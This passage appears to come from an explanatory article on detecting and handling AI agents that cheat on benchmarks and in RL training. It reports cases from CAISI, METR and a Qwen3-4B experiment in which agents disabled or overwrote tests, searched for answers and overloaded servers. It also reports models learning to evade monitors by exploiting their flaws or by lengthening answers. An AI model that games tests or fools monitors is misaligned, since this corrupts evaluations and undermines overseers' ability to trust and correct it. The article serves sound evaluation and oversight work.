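The three false accusations matter more than a reader might assume from the 96% figure. Zheng and colleagues don't explain them individually, but a verdict that covers attempts can wrongly implicate an honest agent that was only exploring, and some verdicts depend on a language model's interpretation. BenchShield limits this risk by attributing a problem to the task unless there is positive evidence against the agent.

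Suppose that 10 of 1,000 runs on vulnerable tasks involve cheating. At the measured rates, BenchShield would correctly flag about 8 of the 10 cheating runs and wrongly flag about 59 of the 990 honest ones, so about seven in eight flags would be false. Three cases are too few to measure the false-positive rate precisely, but even a rate of 1% would produce slightly more false flags than correct ones.

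The structural check takes under two minutes and needs no language model. The full audit, with six language-model auditors, costs $5 to $10 per run, so auditing 100,000 training runs would cost $500,000 to $1 million. It seems sensible to run the structural check every time and reserve the full audit for flagged runs and a random sample of the rest. The sample is necessary because the structural check does not flag cases like the dishonest mathematics grader.

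### What a transcript can show

Zheng and colleagues also gave a language model only the task, the transcript and the score, and asked whether the agent had cheated. The model was right 36% of the time, missing 65% of the exploits and wrongly flagging 62.5% of the honest runs. Guessing would have been right about half the time, which suggests that many of these transcripts were misleading. The 36% comes from a separate sample, so it isn't directly comparable with the 96%.

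CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that sends each transcript to three models, along with the score, the intended solution and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People checked every reported case of successful cheating.

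| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of logs in which cheating succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench, a set of hacking challenges | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the code they had to fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version), on exploiting known vulnerabilities | Overloaded the server instead of using the vulnerability | 4.8% |

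In their write-up of the review, Hamin and Edelman present these shares as lower bounds. The logs came from GPT-5 and older models, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI found that every model tried to guess a secret answer on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. Several models edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the scorer restores the tests before grading.

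CAISI's reviewers became much more reliable once they knew the intended solution. Zheng and colleagues' detector didn't have that information, because it saw only the transcript. But CAISI published no overall error rate, so we can't tell how much better its system is. CAISI has since contributed to a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute on building and validating such tools, which it describes in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

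### Zero, discard, rerun or review

Once a run is flagged, the operator can score it as zero, discard it, rerun it or ask a person to review it. This choice can greatly change the result. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. R&D World reports three estimates from the same runs.

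| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding the attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks.

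Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 runs honestly, fails 40 and cheats in 20. Scoring the 20 cheating runs as zero gives a pass rate of 40%, while discarding them gives 50%. Discarding them is accurate only if the agent would have passed those runs without cheating as often as it passed the others, which is unlikely if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve. Repeating each flagged run until it produces no flag also gives about 50%, and gives the agent more chances to cheat undetected.

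CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs by hand when cheating is rare, and having an additional judge fail them automatically when it is common. I would score confirmed cheating as zero in both cases, because discarding runs removes an agent's hardest tasks from its average. As with crashes, the operator should rerun a task only if the agent couldn't have caused the fault. A person should review uncertain flags and inconclusive verdicts before anyone lowers a score, since most accusations may be false when cheating is rare. The operator should choose between discarding runs and scoring them zero before seeing the results, and can publish both scores if they differ a lot.

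Giving an agent a zero for breaking a rule is fair only if the agent could have known the rule. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt banned looking up additional details about a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it legitimate to download the software's source code. The new prompt allows the download and warns that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure. Clearer prompts also reduced false alarms from CAISI's reviewers.

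### Penalties and screening in training

How flagged runs are handled during training also affects what the model learns. A 2025 experiment compared two ways of handling them, using Qwen3-4B and LeetCode programming problems. A function called run_tests() checked each answer, but the model could replace it by defining a function with the same name. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not this loophole.

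Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end it cheated in 79% of test answers. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests.

The researchers then added a monitor to flag cheating. The penalty method subtracted points from flagged answers, while screening left them out of the training update. With a perfect monitor, the final cheating rate was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Screening still allowed training on correct answers that also replaced the tests, which could make replacing tests more common.

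The researchers also made the monitor wrong 10% or 30% of the time. Penalties generally prevented cheating better than screening. Less accurate monitors reduced the model's programming performance under both methods, but with equally accurate monitors, performance was about 2.3 percentage points higher under screening than under penalties, probably because a false penalty teaches the model to avoid something harmless.

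One penalty run with a 90% accurate monitor still ended in widespread cheating, and the reward values help explain why. Let C be the reward for passing, P the penalty, d the share of cheating answers that the monitor flags and e the share of honest answers that it flags by mistake. Cheating earns more on average than failing honestly unless

P > C / (d − e).

The experiment set both C and P to 3. With d = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the penalty would have to exceed 3.75. A penalty equal to the reward is therefore too small for any imperfect monitor. Most penalty runs still stayed clean, perhaps because solving the problem honestly earned far more reward than either alternative. A larger penalty would also penalize an agent more for each false accusation.

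Overall accuracy was a poor guide to a monitor's usefulness. A judge built on Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheating. Its penalties gave some protection but considerably reduced programming performance. When the researchers used the same judge for screening, two of three runs ended in cheating.

### Whether penalties teach concealment

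A model can avoid a penalty by behaving honestly or by fooling the monitor. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* (2025) therefore looks for a method that improves behaviour "without reducing your ability to notice it". The 2025 experiment produced some signs of concealment. In runs that ended in cheating, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one screening run, the answers grew much longer, and the judge was worst at assessing long answers. Screening can also teach evasion, because cheating answers that the monitor misses are still rewarded.

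Such runs were too few to show that the model had learned to evade the monitor. The researchers had also turned off the model's reasoning mode, so the experiment can't show whether penalties teach a model to hide its intentions in its chain of thought.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) provides evidence for both sides. In a similar test-overwriting environment, Qwen3-4B learned to evade highly accurate monitors by exploiting their systematic flaws. When a monitor gave the model more information to learn from, it suppressed cheating better, but the model also evaded it more often. In two other environments, one for medical chat and one for writing biographies, improved monitors reduced cheating from 70–100% to 0%. Penalties can therefore lead to evasion, but they don't always, at least for a model this small.

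An operator who penalizes cheating during training should keep a second detector out of training and compare its findings with those of the detector used for penalties. If the training detector starts to find less cheating but the second doesn't, the model is probably learning to hide it. Where possible, penalties should depend on infrastructure logs instead of the model's text. A misleading code comment may fool a judge, but it can't change a log entry showing that the submission replaced the tests.
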